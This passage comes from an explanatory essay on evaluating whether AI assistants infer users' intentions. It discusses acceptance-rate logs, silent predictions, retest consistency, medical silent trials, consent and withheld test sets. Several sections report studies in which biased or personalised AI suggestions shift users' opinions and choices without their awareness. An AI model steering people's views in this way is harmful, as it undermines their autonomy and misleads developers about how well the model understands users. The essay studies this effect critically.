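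The paper suggests that the texts the learners had just read may have influenced even this result. They chose a profile right after a reading session in which the experimental group's texts suited their profiles. Nine of the 12 learners in that group picked their own profile, compared with five of the 11 in the control group. The difference was not significant at the usual level, but a learner who had just read a page full of sports examples could reasonably conclude that the profile mentioning sport was theirs.

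The alternatives also need to be equally flattering and detailed, or people may choose the more flattering or more detailed one. Even then, a forced choice only ranks the alternatives. If Ana declined a meeting because she was ill, and has to choose between "She needed time for her report" and "She wanted to avoid a colleague", her answer will make a wrong inference look right. Adding "neither" would fix this, but it would also give her an easy way to avoid difficult questions.

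### Showing the inference only after the choice

If Ana sees an inference only after she has replied to the organiser, it can't have influenced that reply, just as a question asked afterwards couldn't have. This fixes the second fault for that one decision, but not the first fault. Seeing the inference may also strengthen her preference for what she chose, since people in Taya and colleagues' experiment liked their real choices more after explaining them.

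Many inferences apply to more than one choice. "You value your privacy" could bear on anything Ana does online, so showing it to her at any point could influence her later choices. The tester could instead test a narrower prediction, such as that she will refuse an app's next request for her location, but that would test only part of the original claim.

The methods work better together. The assistant could record its inference on Monday and wait until Ana has replied. On Friday, it could show her that inference alongside one about a colleague with a similar calendar, and ask her to choose between them. Having to choose would make it harder for her to simply agree, and the inferences could not have affected her reply because she hadn't seen them yet. But if she doesn't know why she declined, this test will only measure which explanation she finds more convincing.

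### What only the user can correct

Sometimes only the user has the facts. In the email study, the participant who complained about the confidence level had received a phishing email, and the system had treated the email's subject as one of their interests. Another participant pointed out that the emails in that account didn't represent their life. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, one woman explained that the system had observed her only during spring break.

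User ratings are also fairly trustworthy for specific facts. Dickson and Kelly cite evidence that people often have no trouble telling true from false feedback when it is specific. When participants in the five-day study confirmed where they worked or what they researched, the Barnum effect could have had little influence on their answers. They hesitated more over judgments about themselves. One participant marked "P4 is unhappy with their job" as correct, but treated such statements as entertainment and gave them little weight. A tester who averages that rating with the one about P4's employer combines a casual reaction with a reliable report.

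It would be better to report the two kinds of statement separately and pay particular attention to rejections that come with a reason. One man in Zhao and colleagues' study read the system's inference that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research. At first he wondered whether he had a problem. He then agreed that the two competed for his time, but disagreed that this was bad for him. A single accuracy rating could not have recorded that the system was right about how he spent his time but wrong about what he wanted.

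## Does accepting a suggestion show that the system read the user correctly?

Most assistants in everyday use act on an inference and log the user's reaction, rather than asking the user to rate the inference. If Ana's assistant drafts a refusal, it logs an acceptance when she sends the draft and a dismissal when she deletes it. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that users accept.

Developers have good reasons to rely on records of how users respond to suggestions. These records take almost no effort to collect, cover every user every day, and come from choices with real consequences. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) say in *Deep Personalization* that a central difficulty in personalising an agent is learning about the user without repeatedly asking. They propose learning from what people do after the agent acts, such as engaging with a suggestion, dismissing it or asking for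 help later.

But the log looks the same whether Ana had already decided to decline, was undecided and took the easiest option, or had planned to go until the suggested excuse changed her mind. The assistant correctly inferred an existing intention only in the first case.

People accept suggestions that don't match anything they had in mind. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with an autocomplete assistant, then replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. Writers mostly accepted a suggestion if they agreed with it, and some accepted anything that didn't contradict their argument. One agreed with points they "hadn't actually thought of at the time". Another came to trust the assistant and began pressing Tab without reading the whole sentence. A third disagreed with the assistant but accepted a few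 suggestions to see how it worked, while thinking about how to delete them. All of these would count as successes if the system were judged by its acceptance rate.

### A week with Coco

Shao and colleagues' own agent, Coco, shows how much can hide behind a rising score. Coco watches a user's screen and decides when to offer help. Ten people used it for a week of ordinary computer work, while it revised its own instructions in response to their reactions. The researchers counted three kinds of event:

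- **True positive:** the user gave a suggestion a thumbs-up.
- **False positive:** the user gave a suggestion a thumbs-down, or dismissed it without opening the full text.
- **False negative:** the user asked for help, by typing or speaking, when Coco had stayed silent.

They combined the counts into an F1 score, which penalises both unwanted suggestions and missed needs:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}.$$

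A perfect record scores 1, and a record with no thumbs-up scores 0. The ten users' average rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. Shao and colleagues call this an "F1 proxy" because the three events only stand in for whether the user needed help.

They also note that the count of false negatives may be too low, because people can want help without asking for it. Suppose that in one day a user approves five suggestions, rejects five and asks for help five times, which gives a score of 0.50. If the user would have welcomed help at 15 other moments but said nothing, the true score would be 0.29. The definitions also leave out suggestions that a user opened and read but didn't rate.

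On the first day, six of the ten users scored zero because Coco made no suggestion they found helpful. If 0.199 is the average for that day, the other four must have averaged about 0.50, almost as high as the whole group's average at the end. Much of the rise may therefore have come from Coco starting to make acceptable suggestions to those six, rather than from it understanding all ten users steadily better.

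Coco probably did get better at judging when to help. One researcher examined what Coco had learned on their own computer. By the second day, it had learned to offer help when "TODO" appeared on the screen. By the fifth day, it had learned to help when the researcher was filling in a TODO but not when they were scrolling through the document. Adaptation also raised scores on a synthetic benchmark, whose simulated users could not change their habits in response to Coco.

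But real users could have changed as well. They may have learned which suggestions were worth opening, or waited for Coco to help instead of asking, which would reduce the false negatives. A user who noticed that "TODO" brought help could start typing it more often, and this would look as if Coco had learned the user's habits.

A suggestion can also create the wish it appears to satisfy. One participant was studying new material when Coco offered to write quiz questions for her. She liked the idea and used it repeatedly, and over the following days Coco became better calibrated to this habit. Her later thumbs-ups would accurately reflect that she wanted quizzes, but she may not have wanted any before Coco suggested them.

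The study can't separate these explanations, because everyone used a version of Coco that adapted to them. If some participants had used a version that never changed, any rise in their scores would have come from the users.

### Suggestions that change what people write and choose

The student welcomed her new habit and knew where it came from. But writing assistants can change what people say and believe without their noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) found that an assistant with a built-in opinion shifted what people wrote and how they answered a survey afterwards.

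*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, confirmed this in two larger experiments with 2,582 participants in total. People wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, and some of them had autocomplete that the researchers had deliberately biased. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. About three quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

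The shift towards the AI's opinion also appeared in participants who accepted none of its suggestions. Dismissing a suggestion therefore does not show that the user's own view was unchanged.

Bhat and colleagues looked for similar traces in the text of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it. Those who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or online bullying, had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. When the researchers counted only words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. If 20% of people would normally mention a topic, these ratios correspond to about 50% mentioning it at all and 29% mentioning it in their own words.

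Some of this association could come from what people had already typed, since the assistant based its suggestions on that text, and Bhat and colleagues say their work is "not strictly causal". But people whose assistant favoured social media wrote more about its benefits, such as global connections, while those with a critical assistant wrote more about harms such as addiction. That difference is hard to explain without the suggestions. The effect would probably be smaller with an ordinary assistant, because the experimenters designed these to push an opinion.

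Rejected suggestions also influenced users. Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed disliked a suggestion so much that they wanted to argue against it. A log would show a rejection followed by the user's own words, even though the suggestion had determined the subject.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tests whether letting people edit a suggestion before accepting it is enough to prevent distortion. In its main study, 1,501 people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a political proposal, then edited an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which was which. Comparing the ratings can reveal a distortion that the writer has approved, which an acceptance rate can't do.

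The same problem arises when people choose between options. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) asked 240 people with some investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. Each person then discussed the companies with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the experimenters had assigned in rotation regardless of the participant's views.

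The AI used the same facts about the companies and the same sequence of arguments for everyone, but for half of the participants it related the arguments to their circumstances and values, such as job, income, age and household. With personalisation, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. The odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the AI's conversational style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

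Rahman and colleagues found that personalising the AI made no detectable difference to seven ratings, including the quality of its answers, whether its ranking was right, how intelligent it seemed and how far people trusted it. An unplanned follow-up check suggested that any differences in six of the ratings were small, but it left likeability uncertain. People did notice some influence, and their average rating of how much the AI had affected them rose from 4.46 to 5.20 out of 7. Those who had disagreed with the AI most at the start were less likely to think it was right, yet they moved furthest towards it, partly because they had the most room to move.

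Knowing people's circumstances made the AI in this experiment more persuasive but no better at predicting their choices, because its recommendations came from a rotation and contained no inference about what anybody wanted. If a company compared a personalised adviser with a generic one in this way, more customers would follow the personalised adviser, and the company might wrongly conclude that it understood them better.

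### How an accepted suggestion becomes a preference

As with displayed forecasts, these influences do more damage when developers retrain the system on people's reactions. The log records that people followed a suggestion, but not that some of them would have done something else without it, so the next version makes the same suggestion more often.

Suppose users receive 1,000 invitations in each round. They decline 40% of those that come without a drafted refusal and 70% of those that come with one. The assistant drafts refusals for a random 40% of invitations in the first round. In each later round, it drafts them for a random share equal to the share that users declined in the previous round.

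| Round | Refusals drafted | Drafts sent | Total declined | Would have declined without drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 280 | 520 | 400 |
| 2 | 520 | 364 | 556 | 400 |
| 3 | 556 | 389 | 567 | 400 |

The acceptance rate is 70% in every round, although the assistant has no information about which invitations people want to decline. Of the 389 drafts that users send in the third round, about 222 are for meetings they would have declined anyway, and the other 167 are for meetings they declined only because of the drafts. The log does not distinguish between the two groups. A developer who tested new models on this log would prefer a model that estimated the users' rate of declining at 57% over one that estimated it at 40%, even though users would decline 40% of invitations on their own.

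In this example, the total levels off at about 571. Habits that users form from the drafts would distort the log further, as would users deliberately steering the system.

Coco learns from reactions in much the same way, treating engagement as evidence that it was right to step in and rejection as evidence that it was wrong. Shao and colleagues worried about the opposite loop, in which the agent avoids rejection by making fewer suggestions and then gets too little feedback to improve. They therefore have a model search the record for signs of missed opportunities, such as a user repeating the same operation or turning to a chatbot. They acknowledge that these are only possible needs, not confirmed preferences, and warn that continual adaptation could reinforce bad habits or fit the agent too closely to a passing phase.

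### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Researchers studied this problem in online shops and recommendation systems long before assistants like Coco existed. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) calls it *algorithmic confounding*, where a system learns from behaviour that earlier recommendations have shaped. The paper finds that this makes users behave more alike with each cycle and leaves some users with choices that suit them less well. However, *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) found that feedback can sometimes make behaviour less alike. Developers therefore can't correct their logs by assuming that feedback always distorts them in the same direction.

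In older work, researchers studied how many clicks on recommendations would have happened without them. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. If the shopper would have searched for a hat anyway, they call this a convenience click. A causal click is one that would not have happened without the recommendation.

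They separated the two with nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people. They looked for products whose pages suddenly received at least five times their usual traffic, for example after the author of a book appeared on television, while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed fairly steady. The steady direct visits suggest that interest in the recommended products had not otherwise grown, so any extra clicks on them were probably due to the recommendations. About 3% of the extra visitors clicked on a recommendation. Applied to normal traffic, that rate accounts for at most about a quarter of the usual clicks on recommendations, so the other 75% or more would probably have happened anyway.

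Sharma and colleagues caution against applying this figure to other products or sites. People who arrive during a surge may also differ from ordinary shoppers. If they are only curious about something they saw on television, they may be less likely to click on anything else, which would make the recommendations look less influential than they are. But other methods also suggest that counting clicks exaggerates a recommender's influence. *Split-door criterion* (2016), which also used Amazon browsing data, found that a simple count overstated the effect at least twofold. Sharma and colleagues describe an experiment on a Latin American shopping site in which recommendations increased the pages each user viewed by 5% to 9%, whereas recommenders usually account for 10% to 30% of a site's activity by simple counts.

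These results are disappointing for a shop, because its recommendations bring in less business than it thought, but they are more encouraging for someone testing intent inference. In a convenience click, the recommender points to something the person would have looked for anyway, which is close to what a correct inference should do. The acceptance rate counts both these clicks and the ones the recommender caused, so a system can raise it by understanding people better or by persuading them more.

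In a newer experiment, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it 32.72% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. At these rates, an AI that matched 60% of people's first answers would match 73% of their final ones. A log of only the final answers would therefore overstate how well the AI predicted people's own judgments by 13 points, because it would include answers people changed after seeing the AI's.

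### When usefulness matters more than foresight

A developer could reply that none of this matters if the suggestions are useful. People don't always know what to ask for, and an assistant that only predicted what they would do unaided could never have introduced the student to quizzes. If she learns more as a result, it seems unreasonable to mark the suggestion down because she hadn't wanted it beforehand.

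This is a good reply when the claim is that an assistant helps people, but acceptance is weak evidence of help, too. The writers in the 2023 experiment took nearly a third of their text from the AI, yet finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone, partly because they had to read the suggestions. In the stock experiment, several rankings were reasonable, so a change of mind didn't show that the decision had improved. Shao and colleagues themselves want future evaluations to measure learning, agency and lasting benefit as well as whether people accept suggestions.

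The reply also fails when an assistant acts without checking first. If Ana lets her assistant decline meetings while she is on a flight, she has no draft to consider, and a surprise that might have been useful as a draft could make her miss a meeting she wanted to attend. The assistant has to predict correctly what she would have chosen.

Acceptance supports a narrower claim about how people respond to a particular kind of suggestion. If Ana sends 70% of the meeting refusals her assistant drafts this month, she will probably send about 70% of similar drafts next month, provided her workload and the way the assistant presents the drafts stay much the same. That prediction helps a developer decide whether to keep the feature. But Ana might have declined only 40% of those meetings if she had written the replies herself.

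## What can be learned from predictions that nobody sees until the choice is made?

Silent predictions can show how well an assistant anticipates Ana's replies when she sees no draft. But hiding the predictions is not enough to make the measured accuracy trustworthy.

### Setting up the test

A sound protocol has five steps.

1. **Fix the question and the horizon.** "Will Ana decline?" is too loose. A better question is "At 5 p.m. on Wednesday, will Ana's reply to this invitation be yes, no or nothing?" The makers also decide beforehand how to count a meeting that the organiser cancels.
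2. **Record the prediction.** The assistant stores its answer, its confidence, the time and the version of the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), which proposes a similar test for predictions about heart patients, calls for a locked model, meaning one that nobody updates partway through. It also wants a count of the patients the model cannot handle.
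3. **Keep the prediction from Ana and from every component that acts.** The drafting and reminder features are obvious examples. A feature that sorts invitations is easier to miss. If it puts likely refusals at the bottom of the list, Ana may reach them so late that she has to decline.
4. **Wait.** Nobody asks Ana about the meeting until the deadline has passed.
5. **Score everything.** The tester counts every prediction and compares the total with a simple rule. If Ana accepts 60% of invitations, always predicting "yes" scores 60%, so an assistant that scores 62% has learned very little about her.

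How to interpret a prediction's accuracy depends on how long before the choice it was made. An assistant that waits until Ana's cursor is moving towards "decline" will almost always be right, but that accuracy is useless if the finished product has to draft a reply as soon as the invitation arrives. In the test, the assistant should make its predictions when the product would have to act.

A time stamp shows that a prediction came before the choice, and sealing the record also shows that nobody has changed it since. To seal it, the tester can leave a copy with an outsider or publish a hash, a short code computed from the record that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. Sealing helps with honest mistakes as well as fraud. If a prediction reads only "Ana protects her time", a tester who knows that she declined a meeting will probably call it correct, but it would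 also have explained her accepting a short meeting to avoid a long one. A tester who has to seal the prediction first has a reason to word it so that the choice could prove it wrong.

A tester can still seal many predictions and open only the good ones. Suppose ten versions of the assistant guess at random on 20 invitations. There is a 45% chance that at least one version gets 14 or more right, an apparent accuracy of at least 70%. The tester therefore also has to seal a complete list of the versions and invitations in the test.

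### Old logs as a shortcut

Testing on old records takes less effort. The tester gives the assistant Ana's calendar as it stood on some Monday last year, asks for a prediction, and looks up what she did. The prediction cannot have influenced her choice because the assistant made it afterward.

But if last year's assistant was already drafting refusals, the log includes some refusals that the drafts caused. A tester can sometimes correct for this. Alongside silent trials, *AI as an intervention* recommends causal off-policy evaluation for old medical records. This method uses records made under one system to estimate what would have happened under another. If the old assistant drafted refusals for a random 40% of invitations and logged which ones, the tester can study Ana's replies to the other 60%. If it drafted a refusal for every invitation from Marcus, the log contains no example of Ana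 answering him unaided, so the tester can't estimate how she would have answered by reweighting the records.

Even a log from before the assistant existed can reveal the choice that a model is supposed to predict. For example, a "room released" field may be filled in only for meetings that people declined. A live prediction can't use information that doesn't exist yet. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) points out that a silent test also shows whether a model's inputs arrive reliably and whether it runs fast enough to be practical.

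### Predicting two minutes of phone use

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used old records to test how well a model can predict what people do next on their phones. (Shaikh also led the work on the general user model.) The records were 1.9 million screenshots from 20 people over four weeks in spring 2021. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, turned them into about 360,000 descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds.

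The researchers trained a separate predictor, called LongNAP, for each person on the first two weeks of their data and tested it on the fourth week. At each point, it read the person's last 16 actions, searched its notes on their earlier behaviour, and predicted their next eight actions, which covered about two minutes of phone use.

The same eight actions can be described in many ways, so another language model judged how similar each predicted sequence was to the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. LongNAP averaged 0.38, and the best method it was compared with averaged 0.27. 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, the threshold for being well aligned. Its confidence was measured by how closely 20 predictions for the same moment agreed. At the 90th percentile of confidence, 25.9% of predictions were well aligned.

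These figures are low, but the task is far harder than predicting yes or no, and LongNAP learned something about individuals. For five of the people, the predictors trained on their own histories averaged 0.38, compared with about 0.26 for a single predictor trained on ten other people.

The meaning of a score of 0.5 is less clear. To check the judge, two of the researchers made a total of 300 comparisons between pairs of predictions, each time picking the one closer to what the person had done. They preferred LongNAP's predictions 79% of the time, so they agreed with the judge about the best method, but they disagreed with it about some of the weaker ones. The judge gave a conventionally trained model an average of 0.21 and the same model prompted with examples from the user's past an average of 0.20, but the researchers clearly preferred the prompted model, which won 45% of its comparisons,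 while the trained one won 29.5%. Comparing pairs also can't show that 0.5 is the right cutoff between good and bad predictions.

The labels describing what people actually did also contain errors. When the researchers tested their labelling method on recordings of computer use, giving it only screenshots as they had for the phones, its descriptions scored 0.60 against human ones. A correct prediction could therefore score lower because the label was wrong. LongNAP was also trained on the judge's scores, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that over longer training runs a model may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

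Even if LongNAP predicted every action correctly, that would not show that it had inferred anyone's intentions. One participant used their phone almost entirely for online surveys and was among the easiest to predict. Predicting that this person will press "next" doesn't require inferring whether they want the money, enjoy the questions or are putting something off. Another spent the day looking at houses on a map, which is equally consistent with planning to buy and with daydreaming. Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether LongNAP's written reasoning about such habits is accurate. They also mention habitual procrastinators, whose most likely actions in the next two minutes may be the opposite of what they intend to do.

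### How often people repeat themselves

People don't always make the same choice twice, so no predictor can be right about them every time. Testers therefore often compare a predictor's score with retest consistency, which is how often people repeat their earlier choice or answer.

The best-known example is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), in which an AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later. A language model read each person's interview and predicted their answers.

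*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the project's original headline figure of 85% was a normalised score, meaning the simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. Park and colleagues have since revised the study with newer models and now give raw figures. The last column below divides these by the retest consistency of 79.5%.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Normalised |
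|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person's own answers, repeated | 79.5% | 100% |

A predictor can get a normalised score of 75% by giving everybody the same answers, so any normalised score should come with the raw score and a simple baseline.

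The interview may also have made people easier to simulate. They had just spent two hours describing their lives, and some may have tried to give survey answers that matched what they had said.

Normalised scores also suggest that 100% is the limit, which is wrong. Suppose Ana accepts a certain kind of invitation 90% of the time, and that each choice is independent of the last. If she answers two such invitations, the chance that she gives the same reply to both is

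$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82.$$

Her retest consistency is 82%, but a rule that always predicts "accept" is right 90% of the time. The rule is more accurate because her own earlier reply is an unreliable guide to what she usually does. When she declines the first invitation, as she does 10% of the time, predicting that she will also decline the second is usually wrong.

The same consistency can also come from a person whom nobody could predict more than 82% of the time. Suppose Ben's reply is completely settled for 64% of invitations, and he is equally likely to accept or decline the other 36%. He repeats himself on all of the settled ones and half of the others, which makes 82%. The best possible predictor is right 82% of the time for the same reason. An assistant that scores 82% for both people has done as well as possible with Ben but has missed an easy eight points with Ana. With only two answers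 per person, the tester cannot tell these cases apart. Many repeated choices of the same kind would help.

Correlations can mislead in a similar way. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), a study of language-model training, uses a standard result from neuroscience that a predictor's correlation with noisy measurements can be as high as the square root of their reliability. In the revised simulations, people's two sets of answers to questions with ordered options correlated at 0.76, so a predictor could in principle reach about 0.87. The best prompted simulation reached 0.64. A tester who treats 0.76 as the limit would think this simulation is closer to perfect than it is.

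Retest consistency has other faults as a benchmark. People may raise it by remembering their first answers and repeating them to seem consistent. It may also fall when they change their minds for good reasons. For example, an assistant with information about Ana's new manager could predict her next reply better than her last reply does.

Newer work on digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, measures more than the share of matching answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used data from 2,058 people who had repeated 17 tasks, most of them classic tests of biased judgement. It measured accuracy and whether the twins reproduced the differences between people and each person's own pattern of answers. A twin that always gives the typical answer can do well on accuracy and badly on the other measures.

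Choices can also be harder to predict than opinions. Park and colleagues had participants play five games with real money, including one where they decided how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about as far off as predicting the group's average choice for everyone (0.28). When people played the games again, their own choices differed by only 0.21. So the interviews helped the model predict people's answers about politics and religion, but not their choices in the games.

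### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have more experience with silent prediction than the makers of AI assistants do. In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about current patients, but the doctors treating those patients cannot see them.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at a Toronto children's hospital in which doctors did not see a model's predictions. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would eventually need surgery. From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated patients as usual, while a separate research team recorded the predictions and later collected the doctors' decisions about surgery. Hiding the predictions mattered because they were checked against those decisions. If the doctors had seen "needs surgery", they might have operated for that reason, and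 the model would have looked right.

On old records, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so guessing scores 0.50. In the silent trial, the model scored 0.50. At the cutoff the researchers had chosen, it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructions were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main fault was that the model had learned from JPEG images and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85. But they had used the trial's outcomes to find the fault, so 0.85 was no longer the accuracy of a silent prediction. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, in which it scored 0.91.

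A hospital in Zürich used the same approach to predict patients' behaviour, namely whether they would miss an MRI scan. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) defined a missed appointment in advance as one that the patient skipped or cancelled with less than two days' notice, and their model made each prediction three to five working days ahead. The model's AUROC fell from 0.65 on old records to 0.61 in a silent test covering 13 months and 5,882 appointments.

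McMahon and colleagues attribute part of the drop to changes at the hospital. For example, an appointment with no recorded reason had been a strong sign that the patient wouldn't come, but staff were leaving the reason blank less often. The original test could not reveal this because it used a random fifth of the appointments from the same years as the training data. Testing on the most recent year would have been fairer.

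These two cases fit a wider pattern. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found that models that performed well on old records often performed worse in new settings, though at least one remained stable. There is still no standard way to run a silent trial.

The Zürich project also shows that a silent test reveals little about whether a model's predictions are useful. After the test, staff phoned a random selection of the patients whom the model considered most likely to miss their scans. Of the 274 patients they tried to reach, 21.9% missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% of 460 similar patients whom they didn't call. The model could identify patients at higher risk, but trying to call them made almost no difference to how many missed their appointments. Patients who answered the phone missed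 fewer appointments than those who didn't, but people who answer their phones may be more reliable anyway.

### When the user can respond

An assistant that predicts well while its predictions are hidden may do badly once people can react to them, and the reverse is also possible. The problem is clearest in research on brain-computer interfaces, which let a paralysed person move a cursor by thinking about movement. A program called a decoder infers the intended movement from the activity of brain cells. Researchers can test a decoder offline, on recorded activity, or online, where it moves the cursor and the user sees the result. According to *Closed-loop motor imagery EEG simulation for brain-computer interfaces*, a large share of the research on improving decoders tests them only offline.

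*Less is more* (Alcolea, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of test with 48 able-bodied people. Each wore a glove that tracked their finger joints, and a neural network turned the finger movements into simulated brain signals. One of four decoders then converted these signals into cursor movements. Participants first copied set hand postures while a cursor moved to a target by itself, which provided data to calibrate the decoder. They then controlled the cursor themselves and tried to hit up to 64 targets.

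How well a decoder reproduced the calibration movements was uncorrelated with how many targets the person hit afterwards (*r* = −0.03). People averaged 59 hits with a decoder that could pick from only nine commands, such as "slowly left" or "stop", and between 17 and 36 with three decoders that allowed any speed and direction. The nine-command decoder's movements were steadier, which probably made them easier to learn and correct.

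The offline score was a weaker test than a true silent prediction because it came from data that had also calibrated the decoder, and the experiment used finger movements in a glove rather than brain signals. But work with people who have implants supports the same conclusion. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* explains that decoders tuned offline can perform worse than expected online because the usual calibration ignores how the user, the decoder and the task affect one another.

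Ana can correct her assistant, though not many times a second. Suppose one assistant wrongly drafts a refusal for 20% of invitations and shows her each draft, while another wrongly declines 10% without telling her. The second would be more accurate in a test where she doesn't see the predictions, but she would be right to prefer the first because she can delete a wrong draft.

### Consent without a warning each time

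Hospitals often run silent trials without asking each patient for consent. The Zürich researchers had a waiver to use appointment records. In a test of AI on chest X-rays in England, reported in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), local managers could approve the work as a service evaluation because no doctor saw the output and care did not change. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) says that silent studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review.

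This is a weak precedent for a personal assistant. A hospital already holds the scans to treat people, and a kidney doesn't behave differently when a model analyzes its scans. Ana's assistant would have to read her messages for a new purpose, and some of its predictions could be sensitive, for example that she is about to resign. Even a sealed record of that prediction could leak to her employer. Even if no harm came of it, the makers would have studied her without giving her a say. Patients may not know much about such projects either. Kwong and colleagues surveyed families and found gaps in the families' understanding of how the model would be used.

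If the makers tell Ana before every prediction, though, they may change her choices, as the experiments with supposed AI predictors showed. General consent in advance is a reasonable compromise. The makers could tell her that over the next six months the assistant will sometimes predict what she is about to do, hide the prediction, and compare it with what she then does. She could refuse, leave at any time, or exclude her medical appointments.

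Participants aren't told when predictions will be made, so they can't treat the predicted decisions differently from the rest. But knowing about the study may still slightly affect all their decisions. The system's makers can test for this without deceiving anyone by reminding randomly chosen participants about the study on random days. If people become harder to predict after a reminder, awareness is affecting the results. Finding no change would be only partly reassuring, because the participants who got no reminder also know about the study.

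Debriefing lets Ana see afterwards what the assistant predicted and have the records deleted. It can't replace consent, since she can no longer refuse. It also exposes her to the predictions, so it should wait until the makers have collected all their data. They should also report how many predictions people deleted. If people mostly delete correct predictions that embarrass them, the remaining ones will understate the assistant's accuracy.

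Asking for consent can bias the results no matter when users are asked, because people who agree may differ from people who refuse. If 30% of users take part and the assistant predicts 75% of their choices correctly, it could be much worse at predicting the choices of the other 70%, who may be more private or less regular in their habits. Secret testing would reveal any difference, but only by studying people who would have refused. It is better to claim the 75% accuracy only for people who agreed.

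## How can a system be tested while people are using it?

Once people rely on Ana's assistant, its makers can't go back to a fully silent test without taking the product away from everyone, but they can withhold it from a few decisions at a time. A withheld set is a random selection of people, periods or decisions for which the assistant still records its inferences but does nothing with them. Because the invitations in the set are chosen at random, they should otherwise resemble the rest, so a difference in accuracy too large to be luck must come from exposure.

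Suppose users answer 10,000 invitations in a month, and the makers withhold the assistant's drafts and messages for a random 1,000. Its predictions turn out to be right for 62% of the withheld invitations and 78% of the others. The 62% estimates its silent accuracy, with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{1000}} \approx 0.03,$$

or 3 points. The other 9,000 decisions add little uncertainty, so the gap of 16 points, which is the effect of exposure, also has a margin of about 3 points. The earlier formula for shown accuracy now has only one unknown, the share of followers:

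$$s = \frac{0.78 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} = \frac{0.16}{0.38} \approx 42\%.$$

This figure is less certain than the gap. If 10% of users did the opposite of what they saw, 58% would have to be followers to produce the same two scores. If the assistant would otherwise have been wrong about every follower, 16% would be enough.

The makers can learn more by separating the predictions by type. Suppose half were "decline" and half were "accept". The "decline" predictions might be right 54% of the time when withheld and 84% when used, while the "accept" predictions only go from 70% to 72%. The averages are still 62% and 78%, but nearly all of the exposure effect comes from the drafted refusals. Without those drafts, users would have accepted or ignored almost half of the invitations the assistant predicted they would decline.

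The assistant skips the draft when it predicts that people will accept, so the invitations it skipped can't replace a withheld set. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) make the same point about medical risk scores in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a fair sample of what happens without scores. If Ana asks for a missing draft, her reply should stay in the withheld set. Users who ask may be the ones who most want to decline, so removing them would skew the comparison, while keeping them only makes the exposure effect look a little smaller.

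### Withholding decisions, weeks or people

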